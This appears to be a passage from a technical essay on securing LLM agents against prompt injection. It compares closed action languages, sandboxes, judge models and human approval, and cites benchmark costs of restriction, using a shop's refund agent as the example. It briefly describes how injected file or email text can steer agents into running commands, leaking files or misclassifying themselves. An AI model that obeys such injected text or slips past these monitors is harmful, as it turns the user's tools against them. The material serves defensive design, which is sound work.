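Like Progent and CaMeL, the judge assumes that the request is trustworthy, so comparing calls with the request gives the shop little protection. If a customer demands a refund of 380 euros, a call for that amount matches the request. Only the shop's own rule would stop the refund, and the monitor should make that numerical comparison. Google Cloud gives a refund limit of 80 dollars as an example of a plain-language rule, but a Cedar condition would enforce the limit exactly and every time.

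A judge is more useful for checking a free-text reply against the order records and the shop's promises. The shop should let the judge change the monitor's "allow" to a "deny" but never the reverse, so that an attacker who fools the judge still can't do anything the monitor forbids.

### Whether guarantees require giving up generality

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Their designs achieve this by making some tasks impossible.

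Their example of an assistant that organises files on a computer shows what is lost at each step:

| Design | What it can do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full shell | Any of the tasks | A file's text can make it run any command |
| Fixed list of commands | Only what the developers foresaw | None from file contents, which the model never reads |
| Commands chosen before reading any files | Tasks where no command depends on an earlier result | "Find" and "move" are enough to put private files on a public drive |
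| A separate model reads each file and returns only a category | Sorting and searching | A malicious file can get itself into the wrong category |

The last design keeps much of the usefulness because sorting files divides neatly into small questions, which programming does not. For a coding agent, the safest design they consider shows the agent only a formal list of the functions in outside code, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent never sees the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

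The opposing argument is that giving up generality limits agents less than it used to, because better models can write in narrow languages and help extend them. Some good evidence supports this. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested agents that had to commit to a plan before operating a computer. With up to five attempts per task, they completed 36.8% or 38.8% of 361 tasks, depending on the models used. The developers gave the planning to stronger models because smaller ones often wrote invalid plans.

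*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise found that the quality of the planner mattered most. The plans have to be far longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 213.3 lines of code compared with 4.9 calls and 51.8 lines. Much of the extra length is for handling the different things that might appear on the screen.

A restricted language isn't always harder to use. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system with its own language for plans. Agents did slightly better in GAAP's language than in Python, possibly because GAAP's language is less rigid. Odersky and colleagues found that agents writing typed Scala completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, without CaMeL's split between two models.

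Models can also help write the rules. Sistla and colleagues had a model draft Tether's policy, tested each draft on recorded runs, and used machine-checked proofs to confirm that seven safety properties still held. They contrast this with SELinux, a permission system for the Linux operating system, whose practical policies took security experts about five years to develop.

The shop could use a model in the same way to draft a statement for replacements, along with its list of effects and some test cases. An administrator would still have to approve it, because adding a statement to the language requires a schema statement. Better models would make the language easier to use and extend, but the guarantee would still depend on what the language leaves out. If the shop approved every addition that a complaint seemed to require, the agent's language would eventually allow almost as much as a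 shell.

### How many tasks restriction costs

Several studies from 2026 measured how many tasks agents fail because of restrictions. *Sapien* (2026) generates a policy for the task without seeing the data the agent will find. Bounded Agents ran once with strict limits and once with simulated human approval for some blocked actions. The figures for GAAP assume that the user agrees to every disclosure.

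| System | Benchmark | Result under restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sapien | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | 1 to 5 fewer tasks completed, depending on the model |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, 80 runs | 43 runs completed, against 45 without a policy |
| GAAP | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | About 4% of tasks failed because of its structure |
| Bounded Agents, with approval | AgentDojo | 8.6 percentage points lower |
| Bounded Agents, strict | AgentDojo | 13.9 percentage points lower |
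| CaMeL | AgentDyn | No tasks completed |

GAAP's developers, who took the last result from the work on AgentDyn, attribute it to CaMeL's inability to plan beyond the first request. GAAP can make further plans as it learns more, but it still fails when one of its plans depends on information that arrives halfway through. In one failed task, the plan had a separate model find an email about a password reset, then used the model's chosen address without checking it.

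Most of the small losses in task completion were measured on AgentDojo, where an agent can nearly always foresee the whole task, so they probably understate the losses on open-ended work. Losses also depend heavily on the kind of restriction. SPA's label checks, for example, nearly halved the number of completed AgentDojo tasks. *Sapien* found that detailed rules need not reduce task completion more than simple ones. On Toolathlon, its agents completed more tasks than agents with a plain list of permitted tools. When its policies blocked valid work, the usual reason was a wrong guess about the data or how the task would unfold.

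The shop can estimate its own loss, which it can't work out from this table, by running the agent on a few hundred old tickets and counting how many the agent has to hand over.

### Dividing a job

Most jobs contain some parts that fit a closed language and some that don't. The following procedure sorts them.

1. **List what people did.** Take a sample of finished cases, such as 200 tickets that staff have closed, and write down every action. Actions that recur are candidates for statements.
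2. **Put an action in the closed language** if its effects are known before it runs and recorded facts can settle whether it is right. A refund qualifies because the amount, the owner and the limit are all on record.
3. **Put it in a sandbox** if it needs a shell or new code. Give the sandbox a copy of the data it needs, no passwords and no network connection. If the results call for a payment or a message, the agent must request it through the closed language, and the results should carry the labels of the data that went in.
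4. **Reduce free text.** Where the content of an argument matters, try a template, a quotation from an approved document, or a separate model that may return only one of a few fixed answers. If none of these works, let the agent write a draft and have a person send it. A judge model can replace the person where mistakes are cheap and there are too many drafts to read.
5. **Give it to a person** if nobody can undo it and no recorded rule settles whether it is right. The person should approve one exact call, as with the 80-euro coffee machine.
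6. **Hand over everything else**, and review these cases regularly. If staff keep taking the same action, an administrator can add a statement for it.

Requests for approval have to be rare, or people will stop reading them. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

For the complaint about the kettle, the division might look like this:

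| Part of the job | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's orders | Closed language | The shop's records show who the customer is |
| Refund up to 50 euros | Closed language | A fixed limit settles it |
| Send the same item again, once, to the address on the order | Closed language, as a new statement | Staff do this often and the cost is known |
| Look at the photo | A separate model without tools | It can answer only "broken", "not broken" or "unclear" |
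| Search two years of returns for faults in this kettle | Sandbox, with customers' names removed | It needs code but no outside connection |
| Explain why two kettles broke | The agent drafts and a person sends | No record shows whether the explanation is true |
| Offer 100 euros as an apology | A person | The shop has no rule for it |

The last two rows don't have to delay the present. The agent can send the new kettle and a stock confirmation straight away, while the explanation waits for somebody to read it.
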